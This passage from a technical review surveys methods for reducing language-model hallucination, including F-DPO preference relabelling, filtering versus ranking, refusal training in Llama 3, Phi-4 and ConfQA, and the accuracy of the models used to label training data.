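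One reason may be that another model wrote the training answers. When Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of answers it had written itself, 77.5% of its sentences were correct, compared with 59.4% when the pairs came from another model. When the preferred answers came from the same model with a reference document in its prompt, the score fell to 39.4%, below the 49.2% it had scored before this training. FLAME's preference data had the same problem when it favoured answers written with retrieved passages.

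The benefit also shrinks on new subjects. After Tian and colleagues trained the chat version on medical questions, its error rate on biographies fell from 22.6% to 20.4%, compared with 17.9% after training on biographies. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested several models and preference-tuning methods and found that factuality on questions unlike the training data rose very little or fell.

### How F-DPO corrects existing preference pairs

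Existing preference data can favour false answers. For example, Chaduvula and colleagues describe a person who prefers a polished answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra". Training on that preference with ordinary DPO would make the false answer more probable.

F-DPO starts from the Skywork collection of about 80,000 preference pairs and changes it in four steps.

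1. **Labelling.** GPT-4o-mini labels every answer 0 for factual or 1 for hallucinated, using the strict prompt that also rejects vague or incomplete answers.
2. **Inventing false answers.** A language model rewrites correct answers to include two or three subtle errors while keeping them fluent and confident.
3. **Balancing.** The researchers combine the original and invented data and select a fixed number of pairs with each combination of labels.
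4. **Swapping.** If the preferred answer is labelled hallucinated and the rejected one factual, the two change places.

The final dataset has 45,000 pairs. Only the preferred answer is factual in 20,000 pairs, both answers are factual in 15,000, and both are hallucinated in 10,000. When both answers have the same label, the original preference is unchanged.

F-DPO also adds a factuality margin to the loss:

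loss = −log σ(*β* × (*m* − *λ* × Δ*h*))

Δ*h* is the rejected answer's label minus the preferred answer's label. After the swap, it is 1 if only the preferred answer is factual and 0 otherwise. The constant *λ* sets the size of the margin and is 100 in the main experiments. For pairs with equal labels, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

The margin keeps training steps strong even after the model ranks a pair correctly. In the Ada Morrow example, where *β* = 0.1 and *m* = 10, ordinary DPO scales the training step by 0.27. The margin raises this factor to σ(9), or almost 1, and it does not fall to 0.5 until *m* reaches 100. F-DPO therefore pushes factual and hallucinated answers much further apart.

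### F-DPO's results by model and test

Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models. The table gives the hallucination rate, here the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10. The held-out test uses Skywork data that the models did not train on, and AlpacaEval has 805 general instructions.

| Model | Held-out: before | Held-out: DPO | Held-out: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | AlpacaEval: DPO | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
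|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% |

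On the held-out test, all seven models had a lower hallucination rate after F-DPO than after ordinary DPO. Six also had a lower rate than before training with F-DPO, while Gemma 2 2B had a higher one. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five models, which supports the claim that general preference data can encourage false answers.

The margin usually mattered more than the swap. In Qwen 3 8B, the swap alone lowered the hallucination rate from ordinary DPO's 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin alone lowered it to 15.0%. But in Gemma 2 9B, the swap alone did slightly better than the full method.

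The held-out test uses the same data source and judge as training, so it is the least independent of the paper's three tests. AlpacaEval shares only the judge, and there the benefit almost disappears. Most models had little room to improve on it, but Qwen 3 8B, which had the largest gain on the held-out test, got slightly worse. A sample of GPT-4o-mini's scores did correlate with human ratings, at 0.8.

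"Hallucination rate" is also a loose description of what the held-out test measures, because of what the Skywork data contains. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 46% of the original pairs concern mathematics or coding, and only about 10% concern information seeking. Another 8% concern safety, and these favour refusals of harmful requests. In one example from Chaduvula and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that complied with a request for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that refused. Some of the fall in the hallucination rate may therefore come from better mathematics or more refusals.

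TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, shares neither the judge nor the data source. The researchers ran it only on Qwen 2.5 14B. They report accuracy at choosing the one correct answer to a multiple-choice question:

| Training | Accuracy on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| SFT | 37.1% |
| SFT on factual answers only | 39.3% |
| Ordinary DPO | 47.2% |
| F-DPO | 58.5% |
| SFT on factual answers, then F-DPO | 56.1% |

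This is the best evidence that F-DPO's benefit is not limited to scores from its own judge. Scores for the written answers did not improve, but those scores measure only how closely the wording matches reference answers.

### Ranking compared with filtering

The TruthfulQA results also compare ranking with filtering. Restricting SFT to factual answers raised accuracy by only 2 points, leaving it well below the untrained model's, while F-DPO scored above the untrained model. But the two methods used different training data and objectives, so factuality labels may not explain the whole difference. FactTune's comparison with SFT does not test filtering, because its SFT model learned from every sampled answer, accurate or not.

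Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, made a fairer comparison by building both kinds of training data from the same scored answers. Qwen 3 8B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and an automatic checker measured the share of correct claims in each. For filtering, they fine-tuned the model on the most accurate answer. For ranking, they used DPO on the two answers with the largest difference in accuracy, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%.

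| Qwen 3 8B | Wrong claims in long answers | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 87.2 | 54.7 |
| Filtering (SFT) | 60.9% | 86.9 | 55.7 |
| Ranking (DPO) | 53.4% | 84.5 | 53.0 |
| Online reinforcement learning | 37.5% | 85.2 | 53.9 |

Ranking reduced the share of wrong claims by 8.5 points, compared with 1 point for filtering. One reason may be that even the most accurate of eight answers can contain many errors. But ranking lowered scores on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, by 2.7 points. In the 4-billion-parameter version, filtering lowered them by 3.5 points and ranking by 4.2, so further training of either kind caused much of the drop in that version.

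In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found larger gains and a larger drawback. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the most accurate of ten answers to each prompt, then trained it with DPO on 3,700 preference pairs. The table shows averages over six tests of long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the new model's answers to the original model's.

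| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% (by definition) |
| Filtering (SFT) | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Filtering, then ranking (DPO) | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Filtering, then online reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Filtering raised precision but removed a quarter of the supported claims. Ranking raised precision further and more than restored the lost detail. The comparison is somewhat biased towards ranking, because the DPO stage also added new prompts and more training.

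The pairs needed similar lengths to produce this result. Accurate answers tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false additions, so without a limit, DPO can train the model to favor short answers instead of accurate ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore excluded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 10%, a limit FactTune did not set. Ranking can still reduce correct detail. On biographies, Gu and colleagues reduced wrong facts from 31.6 to 15.2 with Mask-DPO, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

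### What ranking can cost

The fall in preferred answers from 51.0% to 37.8% shows that an answer can gain correct facts and still become less useful. Precision measures whether claims are true, not whether they answer the question. In early experiments with reinforcement learning, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues asked a model about Leon Wildes, an immigration lawyer. The model gave his profession and then many correct facts about immigration law. Training on pairs ranked only by precision could reinforce the same behavior.

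Training for factuality can also make answers less fluent. Tian and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged FactTune's answers more fluent than the SFT model's in only 33% of cases with the reference-based score, which produced the more accurate version, but in 75% with the confidence-based score.

F-DPO is the main evidence that ranking doesn't have to make a model less helpful. On AlpacaEval, the average helpfulness score that GPT-4o-mini gave changed by less than 0.05 points out of 10 for five of the seven models, rose by 0.3 for Llama 3.2 1B, and fell by 0.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Helpfulness probably changed little in most models because 25,000 of the 45,000 pairs have equal factuality labels, and the model still learns ordinary preferences from them, much as models do from FLAME's helpfulness pairs. However, most models already scored above 8, so this test may miss losses that a direct comparison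 of answers would reveal.

Online reinforcement learning had smaller side effects than filtering in both comparisons. The model keeps writing new answers during training and a checker scores them, so the training signal reflects the model's current errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues reward an answer only if nothing in it contradicts retrieved web pages. In biographies, this reduced the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reward precision and add a bonus when a language model judges the answer better than the original model's. GPT-4o preferred 54.4% of the new answers with the bonus, compared with 43.5% when they rewarded precision alone.

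## Llama 3 and ConfQA: replacing wrong answers with refusals

Preference tuning can only choose among the answers a model gives. If the model never learned when Ada Morrow died, all its sampled biographies may give the wrong year, including the one that preference tuning favors. A developer can instead train the model to decline such questions. The developer must first find out which questions the model cannot answer, and the methods differ mainly in how strictly they judge this.

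### How Meta built refusals for Llama 3

Meta's Llama Team describe their procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They follow the principle that fine-tuning should teach a model to "know what it knows" and not add facts. Llama 3 does most of the work itself:

1. The researchers take a passage from the pretraining data, such as an article about Ada Morrow.
2. Llama 3 writes a factual question about the passage, such as "When did Ada Morrow die?"
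3. Llama 3 answers the question several times from memory.
4. Llama 3 judges whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Llama 3 also judges how informative each answer is. "She died in 1931" is informative, and "She died some time ago" is not.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal to use as the training answer.

The procedure combines an external check with a test of the model's memory, so a consistent but false answer such as 1931 leads to a refusal. Because the answers must be consistently wrong, a question that the model sometimes answers correctly gets no refusal. Gekhman and colleagues found that such partly known facts were the most useful training examples.

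The passage itself can be wrong, because pretraining data contains errors. Meta therefore added a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Meta's account of the procedure gives no number of samples, no threshold, no dataset size and no comparison with a model trained without this data. The benchmarks listed for the fine-tuned models cover general knowledge, mathematics, code, languages, tool use and long documents, but not hallucination. The effect of the refusals alone is therefore unknown.

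### Microsoft's account for Phi-4

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar procedure in more detail. Without this training, the 14-billion-parameter model almost never refused questions it couldn't answer. When asked for the 297th highest-ranked tennis player, for example, it would make up a plausible name.

The researchers ran Phi-4 several times on trivia questions to estimate how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a refusal, and an unanswerable variant of the question. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" became a question about an invented person named Edgar Greenwood.

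For SFT, the training answer was the correct one for questions Phi-4 usually got right, and a refusal for questions it usually got wrong and for all the unanswerable variants. For preference tuning, a correct answer was preferred to a refusal if Phi-4 was sometimes right, and a refusal was preferred to a wrong answer if it was sometimes wrong. A question that Phi-4 got right half the time produced both kinds of preference pair, which together rank a correct answer first, a refusal second and a wrong answer last.

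According to an unsigned online summary of the report, *phi 4*, the share of SimpleQA questions that Phi-4 left unanswered rose from 3.2% to 81.1%, and wrong answers fell from 90% to 15.8%. The remainder, correct answers, fell from 6.8% to 3.1%. About 84% of the answers Phi-4 still gave were wrong, compared with 93% before.

The F-score does not reflect this change. In the report's example, a model goes from 6% correct and 94% wrong answers to 3% correct, 3% wrong and 94% refused. Its F-score falls from 6% to 5.7%, although it now makes almost no false statements. Microsoft accepted a lower benchmark score for Phi-4 because it considered the new behaviour better for users.

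### How ConfQA works

A year after the Llama 3 report, Huang, Xu and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the effect of refusal training in much more detail. In *ConfRAG*, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to decline questions it would get wrong, and called the resulting model ConfQA.

ConfQA first asked models how confident they were in their answers. Their stated confidence was much higher than their accuracy. When Llama 3.1 70B reported 80% confidence on one test, only 33% of its answers were correct.

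The researchers generated training questions from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Each question is about one attribute of one subject, such as the director of a film, and the questions are split evenly between famous, moderately known and obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 70B answered each question, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B compared the answer with the database. The training answer was the database's answer if the 70B model was correct, and "I am unsure about the answer" if it was wrong.

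Every prompt also carried the instruction "Answer only if you are confident". Training took one epoch on just 3,000 examples.

The researchers tested ConfQA on new DBpedia questions and on three sets unlike the training data: SimpleQA, CRAG, and questions from the film database IMDb. Some of CRAG's 642 questions require comparison or reasoning. The first four columns give percentages. The error rate, calculated from the other columns, is the share of attempted questions that the model got wrong. The last column is the researchers' main score.

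| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Error rate when attempting | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia, Llama 3.1 | 52.0 | 26.0 | 22.0 | 33.3 | 26.0 |
| DBpedia, ConfQA | 31.5 | 5.2 | 63.3 | 14.2 | 26.3 |
| IMDb, Llama 3.1 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 34.2 | 31.9 | 23.8 |
| IMDb, ConfQA | 32.5 | 4.2 | 63.3 | 11.4 | 28.3 |
| SimpleQA, Llama 3.1 | 20.0 | 35.9 | 44.1 | 64.2 | −15.8 |
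| SimpleQA, ConfQA | 4.9 | 2.1 | 93.1 | 30.0 | 2.8 |
| CRAG, Llama 3.1 | 58.7 | 25.7 | 15.6 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| CRAG, ConfQA | 39.4 | 4.4 | 56.2 | 10.0 | 35.0 |

The number of wrong answers fell by 80% or more on every test, but the error rate among attempted questions fell by only a half to two thirds. On SimpleQA, ConfQA answered few questions, and almost a third of those answers were still wrong.

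### What the refusals cost

On DBpedia, ConfQA reduced wrong answers by 20.8 points and correct answers by 20.5 points. The paper's score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so it barely changed. The 2-point gain on CRAG is also too small to mean much with 642 questions. The SimpleQA score rose from −15.8 to 2.8, but a model could get most of that gain by refusing every question, which would score 0.

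Comparing ConfQA with random deletion shows how much of its reduction in wrong answers comes from answering fewer questions rather than from choosing which ones to refuse. Randomly deleting Llama 3.1's answers on DBpedia until only as many remained as ConfQA gave would reduce wrong answers from 26.0% to 12.2%, two thirds of the reduction ConfQA achieved. On SimpleQA, random deletion would account for 93% of the reduction.

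ConfQA's refusals are better targeted than random ones. Deleting answers at random on DBpedia would leave 24.5% of questions answered correctly, while ConfQA answered 31.5% correctly with the same number of attempts. It also refused most often on obscure subjects, where the original model was least reliable.

These totals don't show how many refusals were necessary. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests this more directly on SimpleQA. It lets a model decline questions, then asks the declined questions again with a prompt that forces an answer. If the forced answer is correct, the refusal was unnecessary.

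### Training and the instruction work together

Huang and colleagues also tested the training and the instruction separately. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | DBpedia | IMDb | SimpleQA | CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 26.0 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.1 with the instruction | 26.2 | 23.2 | 35.2 | 20.2 |
| ConfQA without the instruction | 17.5 | 16.0 | 26.8 | 23.4 |
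| ConfQA with the instruction | 5.2 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

Training had much less effect without the instruction, which had itself done little before training. ConfQA seems to have learned how to apply "only if you are confident." Developers can therefore make the model more or less cautious by including or omitting the instruction. Without it, ConfQA kept nearly all of the original model's correct answers (57.0% on CRAG, compared with 58.7%) and still made somewhat fewer errors. On DBpedia, it even did better this way by the researchers' own score, at about 32 compared with 26.3.

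The reduction in wrong answers depended on the refusals. When the researchers instead trained the model on the true answer to every question, including those it had got wrong, it left only 2.8% of DBpedia questions unanswered and got 49.2% wrong. The original model, given the same instruction, got 26.2% wrong. Correct answers rose only from 47.0% to 48.0%, so the model had learned to attempt more questions but got few more right, as the imitation explanation predicts.

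The source of the training questions also affected how often the model declined to answer. When trained on questions from MMLU, which mixes facts with reasoning, the model declined 89.8% of DBpedia questions and 92.7% of CRAG questions. Huang and colleagues suspect that MMLU's variety of tasks lowered the model's confidence in general.

ConfQA's training did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model scored 82.7% on MMLU before training and 82.8% after, and its score on a harder version of the test fell from 66.3% to 65.4%. In long answers written without the instruction, factual precision rose from 35.4% to 42.0% on biographies but did not change on Alpaca Fact. The model declined 12.6% of the biography prompts.

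### How strictly to define an unknown question

ConfQA builds on two earlier methods, R-Tuning and IDK (short for "I don't know"). The three methods differ in which questions they treat as unknown.

| Method | A question is unknown if | Training answer for an unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | The answers are consistently informative and wrong | A refusal |
| Phi-4 | The model is usually wrong | A refusal |
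| R-Tuning | The model's one answer is wrong | The true answer, followed by "I am unsure" |
| ConfQA | The model's one answer is wrong | "I am unsure about the answer" |
| IDK | Any of ten answers is wrong | A refusal |

A question that the model answers correctly half the time therefore never gets a refusal under Llama 3's rule, always gets one under IDK's, and may or may not get one under ConfQA's, depending on chance.

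*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the true answer in every training example and adds only a statement of whether the model is sure. After training, the model answers a question and then completes the words "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". The system can discard unsure answers or rank all answers by confidence.

Zhang and colleagues measure the ranking with average precision, which is high if correct answers come before wrong ones. On factual questions from fields absent from the training data, the 13-billion-parameter Llama scored higher with R-Tuning than with ordinary fine-tuning (77.3 compared with 64.1), but the 7-billion-parameter version scored lower (74.6 compared with 78.1).

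On questions with false premises or invented concepts, the same two models declined to answer 95–99% of the time after R-Tuning and 2–35% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that always declined would score 100% on these tests, because none of the questions has a valid answer. Becker and colleagues avoid this problem by testing refusals on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

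*Alignment for Honesty*, a 2023 paper by Yang, Chern and colleagues, proposed measuring both how often a model answers questions it doesn't know and how often it refuses questions it does. The IDK results in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) show why both measures are needed. Cheng, Sun and colleagues had Llama 2 7B Chat answer each TriviaQA question ten times. If all ten answers were correct, one of them became the training answer. Otherwise, the training answer was a fixed refusal. By this rule, 45% of the test questions counted as known.

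| Llama 2 7B Chat | Correct answers | Refusals of unknown questions | Total, called "truthful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| SFT, then preference tuning | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

After SFT, the model declined 84% of the unknown questions but also 43% of the known ones. Preference tuning recovered many of the lost answers. For known questions, its pairs rank a correct answer above a refusal, so the model also learns to avoid unnecessary refusals. On a second set of questions, from Google searches, preference tuning again increased correct answers but lowered the truthful total from 69.9% to 66.5%.

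The truthful total makes cautious models look better than they are. A question that the model answers correctly nine times out of ten counts as unknown, so refusing it counts as a success.

Cheng and colleagues also showed that the labels need to come from the model being trained. When they used labels based on Mistral's knowledge, Llama 2 answered only 18.4% of questions correctly, and the truthful total fell to 69.0%. This was partly because Mistral's data contained more refusals, which made Llama 2 more likely to refuse any question.

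Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B with both earlier methods, using DBpedia questions. They relaxed IDK's rule to require only four correct answers out of five. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Method | DBpedia: correct | DBpedia: wrong | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 24.5 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 13.0 | 31.6 | 13.4 |
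| IDK | 17.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 20.7 | 1.1 |
| ConfQA | 31.5 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 39.4 | 4.4 |

ConfQA gave more correct and fewer wrong answers than R-Tuning on all three tests. On CRAG, 30% of the answers the R-Tuning model still gave were wrong, about the same share as before training, so its refusals there were no better than random. Huang and colleagues suspect that the true answers in R-Tuning's data confuse the model by adding facts that are new to it.

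When IDK answered, it was more accurate than ConfQA, with error rates of 8% on DBpedia and 5% on CRAG, but it answered only about half as often. IDK is more cautious, but neither is better in general.

### Labelling states of knowledge with FAITH

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, replace the division into known and unknown with four states. They sample six answers to each question and calculate two numbers. Consistency is the share of answers that match the reference. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning:

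entropy = −(*p*<sub>1</sub> log *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> log *p*<sub>2</sub> + …)

Each *p* is the probability of one group of answers that mean the same. If all six answers agree, the entropy is zero.

| Six answers | Label | Reward for the state |
|---|---|---|
| All the same and correct | Has knowledge, honest | +2 |
| Varied, at least one correct | Has knowledge, not honest | +1 |
| All the same and wrong | No knowledge, honest | −1 |
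| Varied, all wrong | No knowledge, not honest | −2 |

"Honest" here means only that the model's answers agree with each other. A model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace six times gets the label "honest", although refusals are supposed to prevent this kind of confident error.

The prompt includes the label in words, and SFT trains the model to produce the reference answer. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus the reward for the state. At test time, a separate model predicts the label, and another model uses retrieved Wikipedia passages to correct the answer.

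Dong and colleagues compare FAITH with UAlign, an earlier method that gives the model the two uncertainty scores as numbers. Precision in this study is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly. Truthfulness is the share of all questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and refuses. WebQuestions is the only test whose questions came from different sources than the training data.

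| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA: precision | TriviaQA: truthfulness | WebQuestions: precision | WebQuestions: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 70.8% | 52.6% | 66.5% | 31.2% |
| UAlign | 79.1% | 57.0% | 66.9% | 33.0% |
| FAITH without retrieval | 83.0% | 59.8% | 67.3% | 33.8% |
| FAITH | 84.2% | 60.7% | 68.0% | 34.0% |

The gains over UAlign were clear on TriviaQA but only about 1 point on the new questions. Retrieval helped little and sometimes made results worse. On SciQ, a set of science questions, when retrieval changed whether an answer was correct, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one 60% of the time.

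Verbal labels seem to explain more of FAITH's gain than the reward does. With SFT alone, FAITH's average precision was already 2 points above UAlign's. The reward for the state depends only on the question, so every answer to that question earns the same bonus or penalty, which in principle can't change which answer the model should prefer. The reward formula also gives a refusal no more than a wrong answer, so FAITH mainly trains a model to state what it knows. The main results don't include the wrong-answer and refusal rates needed to compare it with ConfQA.

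### When a refusal helps the user

Whether a refusal is useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Under the scoring rule of Wei and colleagues, in which a wrong answer costs *p* times what a correct one earns, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above

*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

This is 50% if an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good. Applying the rule to the ConfQA results gives the range of *p* in which its refusals do more good than harm.

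| Test | ConfQA beats Llama 3.1 if *p* is above | Refusing everything beats ConfQA if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| IMDb | 0.7 | 7.7 |
| SimpleQA | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| CRAG | 0.9 | 9.0 |

A wrong answer may do little harm to someone settling a pub quiz argument, and on DBpedia the original model would serve them about as well as ConfQA. When someone is checking a drug dose, an error could do far more than nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and in that case even ConfQA answers too often. A stricter method suits such cases better. On DBpedia, for example, IDK scores higher than ConfQA once *p* is above about 4.

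A refusal does much less harm if the system then looks up the answer. ConfRAG, the system that Huang and colleagues built around ConfQA, uses search results when the model says "I am unsure". The model and the search start at the same time. If the model gives an answer, the system stops the search and returns the answer immediately. If the model is unsure, the system waits for the search. The system always uses search for questions about things that change over time.

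The paper's accuracy figure of over 95% assumes a perfect search system that would correctly answer every question the model refused. The results with real search were as follows.

| | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: wrong | SimpleQA: median time | CRAG: correct | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 without search | 20.0% | 35.9% | 0.5 s | 58.7% | 25.7% | 0.5 s |
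| Search for every question | 78.1% | 10.5% | 1.9 s | 61.1% | 23.8% | 1.9 s |
| Search when ConfQA is unsure | 77.2% | 11.5% | 1.8 s | 62.3% | 23.5% | 1.3 s |

ConfRAG was about as accurate as searching every time. It cut waiting time by a third on CRAG but by very little on SimpleQA, where ConfQA was unsure about 93% of the questions.

On CRAG, ConfRAG's use of search brought back most of the wrong answers that refusals had removed. ConfQA alone got 4.4% of the questions wrong, and ConfRAG got 23.5% wrong. Of the questions passed to search, about 41% received a correct answer and 34% a wrong one. Passing a question to search reduces hallucination only if the search system is reliable or can decline to answer.

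The wording of a refusal also affects how useful it is. *Winning Big with Small Models* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about product manuals. To create refusals, the researchers paired 100 training questions with random passages and had Llama 3 respond. When asked about selecting "Dynamic mode", Llama 3 responded that the given section had no information about it. From this response, unlike a plain "I don't know", a user learns that the system understood the question and that another section may have the answer.

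Some errors are hard to turn into refusals. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had guessed, while keeping its answers to 1,000 questions it got right. It then refused 82% of new questions of the first kind. When the 1,000 refusals instead covered false associations, such as Obama and Chicago, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind. The model can learn to recognise guesses because they produce similar hidden states, whereas the hidden states for false associations differ from one another.

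## How accurate the labelling models are, and what their errors do

Every filter, preference pair and refusal described so far depends on labels, some of which are wrong. Researchers usually check a labelling model by comparing a sample of its labels with people's. For example, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (Mi, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% agreement for a system that marks short answers as true or false. Other studies report figures between about 65% and 97%, but for different tasks, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean a better labelling model.

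### What the accuracy figures measure

| Study | Labelling model | What it decides | What it can consult | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | MiniCheck | Whether an article supports a claim | Wikipedia | 83.1% of about 3,000 claims correct |
| *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* | GPT-4o | The same | Wikipedia | 84.3% correct |
| Mi and colleagues | Text matching, an entailment classifier and GPT-4o-mini | Whether a short answer is true | Reference answer | 96.1% agreement with people on 800 labels |
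| Mi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Whether its own short answer is true | Nothing | 64.6% correct |
| *DKL* | Llama 3.1 70B | Whether a question-and-answer pair is good enough to keep | Nothing | About 71% of ill-formed pairs removed |
| *DKL* | Llama 3.3 70B | Whether an answer is correct | Reference answer | 84% of 76 answers from memory, 97% of 35 answers written with passages |

MiniCheck mislabelled about one biography claim in six. Labelling every claim true would have mislabelled 42.6% of them, since 57.4% were true.

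Claim splitting is harder to validate because a sentence can have several reasonable splits. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* compares Mistral 7B's claims with those of InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, for the same sentences. Between 40% and 49% of Mistral's claims matched an InstructGPT claim exactly, and the average score was 0.80 to 0.85 on a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1. This suggests that the two models split text in similar ways, but no person checked whether either had split it correctly.

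The 96% agreement applies to short answers with a known correct answer. The system first looks for matching text, then uses a classifier to test whether the answer and the reference entail each other. GPT-4o-mini labels the remaining answers and can answer "uncertain". Mi and colleagues reviewed the uncertain cases by hand and discarded some, so the figure probably overstates how well the system would do across all answers.

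When Llama 3.1 8B judged its own answers without a reference, it was no more accurate than if it had labelled every answer true. On TriviaQA, its judgements were right 71.4% of the time, and about 72% of its answers were true. On a set of questions from Google searches, its judgements were right 59.1% of the time, and about 67% of its answers were true. A model that gives a wrong answer often lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

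The 71% from *DKL* is the share of ill-formed question-and-answer pairs that the filter removed, not the share of false statements it detected. Three experts read 100 pairs and called 24 of them ill-formed, meaning that the question or answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The filter removed about 17 of the 24. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 51% to 85%.

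The study doesn't report how many well-formed pairs the filter discarded, but the other figures allow an estimate. The filter removed 31% of all pairs. If ill-formed pairs were as common in the full datasets as in the samples, the filter must also have removed about 15% of the well-formed pairs.

*DKL* also shows that labels are less reliable for answers from memory, even when people assign them. Three annotators agreed on 78% of these answers, compared with 95% of answers written with retrieved passages. The answers from memory were longer and often contained invented or irrelevant details, which made it harder to decide whether they were correct overall. The judge was stricter than the annotators. It rejected 8 of the 33 answers from memory that they had accepted, and accepted 4 of the 43 that they had rejected.

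A judge's accuracy on one kind of text poorly predicts its accuracy on another. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 12 sets of claims paired with source documents. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100 but scored 62.3 on summaries of CNN articles and 86.9 on its best set. GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 76.8 when it answered directly and 84.4 when it reasoned first.

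Newer models still make errors. In October 2026, Zangooei and colleagues tested judges on a hallucination task using macro-F1, which averages the scores for hallucinated and clean answers. GPT 5.6 scored 87.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 91.0. Qwen 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 88.7 before fine-tuning and 99.6 after fine-tuning on labelled examples of the same task. General models may therefore fall short largely because they haven't been trained on the dataset's particular definition of a hallucination, which a small model can learn.

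### How much the prompt changes the labels

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues tested how the prompt's definition of a hallucination affects the labels. They took 200 passages from a public collection of web text and other documents, cut off the ending of each, and asked judges to label hallucination in the original ending as "none", "possible" or "definite". The table gives the percentage of endings that each judge labelled "none" under four prompts. GPT-OSS-120B is an open-weight OpenAI model.

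| What the prompt asks for | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending must follow logically from the text before it | 42.5 | 30.0 | 77.9 |
| Only factual correctness matters | 78.9 | 54.0 | 99.5 |
| As above, but plausible invented terms count as "possible" at most | 71.5 | 38.5 | 95.0 |
| As above, and style and odd story events don't matter | 68.0 | 50.5 | 98.5 |

The endings were the same throughout, so the difference between 42.5% and 78.9% comes from the prompt. Part of the reason is that the model answers a different question under each of the first two prompts. A human author often introduces a name or event that nothing earlier in the passage implies. Such an ending fails a test of whether it follows from the text, but may still be true.

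The second pair of prompts was meant to be more lenient, but GPT-4o labelled fewer endings "none" with it. The share labelled "possible" rose from 13.6% under the second prompt to 27.0% under the third, while the share labelled "definite" fell from 7.5% to 1.5%. The effect on a training set would depend on how the developer treats "possible" endings. Under the third prompt, a filter that kept only "none" would discard more of all the endings (28.5%, up from 21%), while a filter that discarded only "definite" would discard fewer.

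The choice of judge mattered as much as the prompt. When asked only about factual correctness, Llama 3 70B labelled nearly every ending "none", while GPT-OSS-120B did so for about half. We can't tell whether either result is right without human labels, because web text contains real errors as well as fiction.

### What a reference adds

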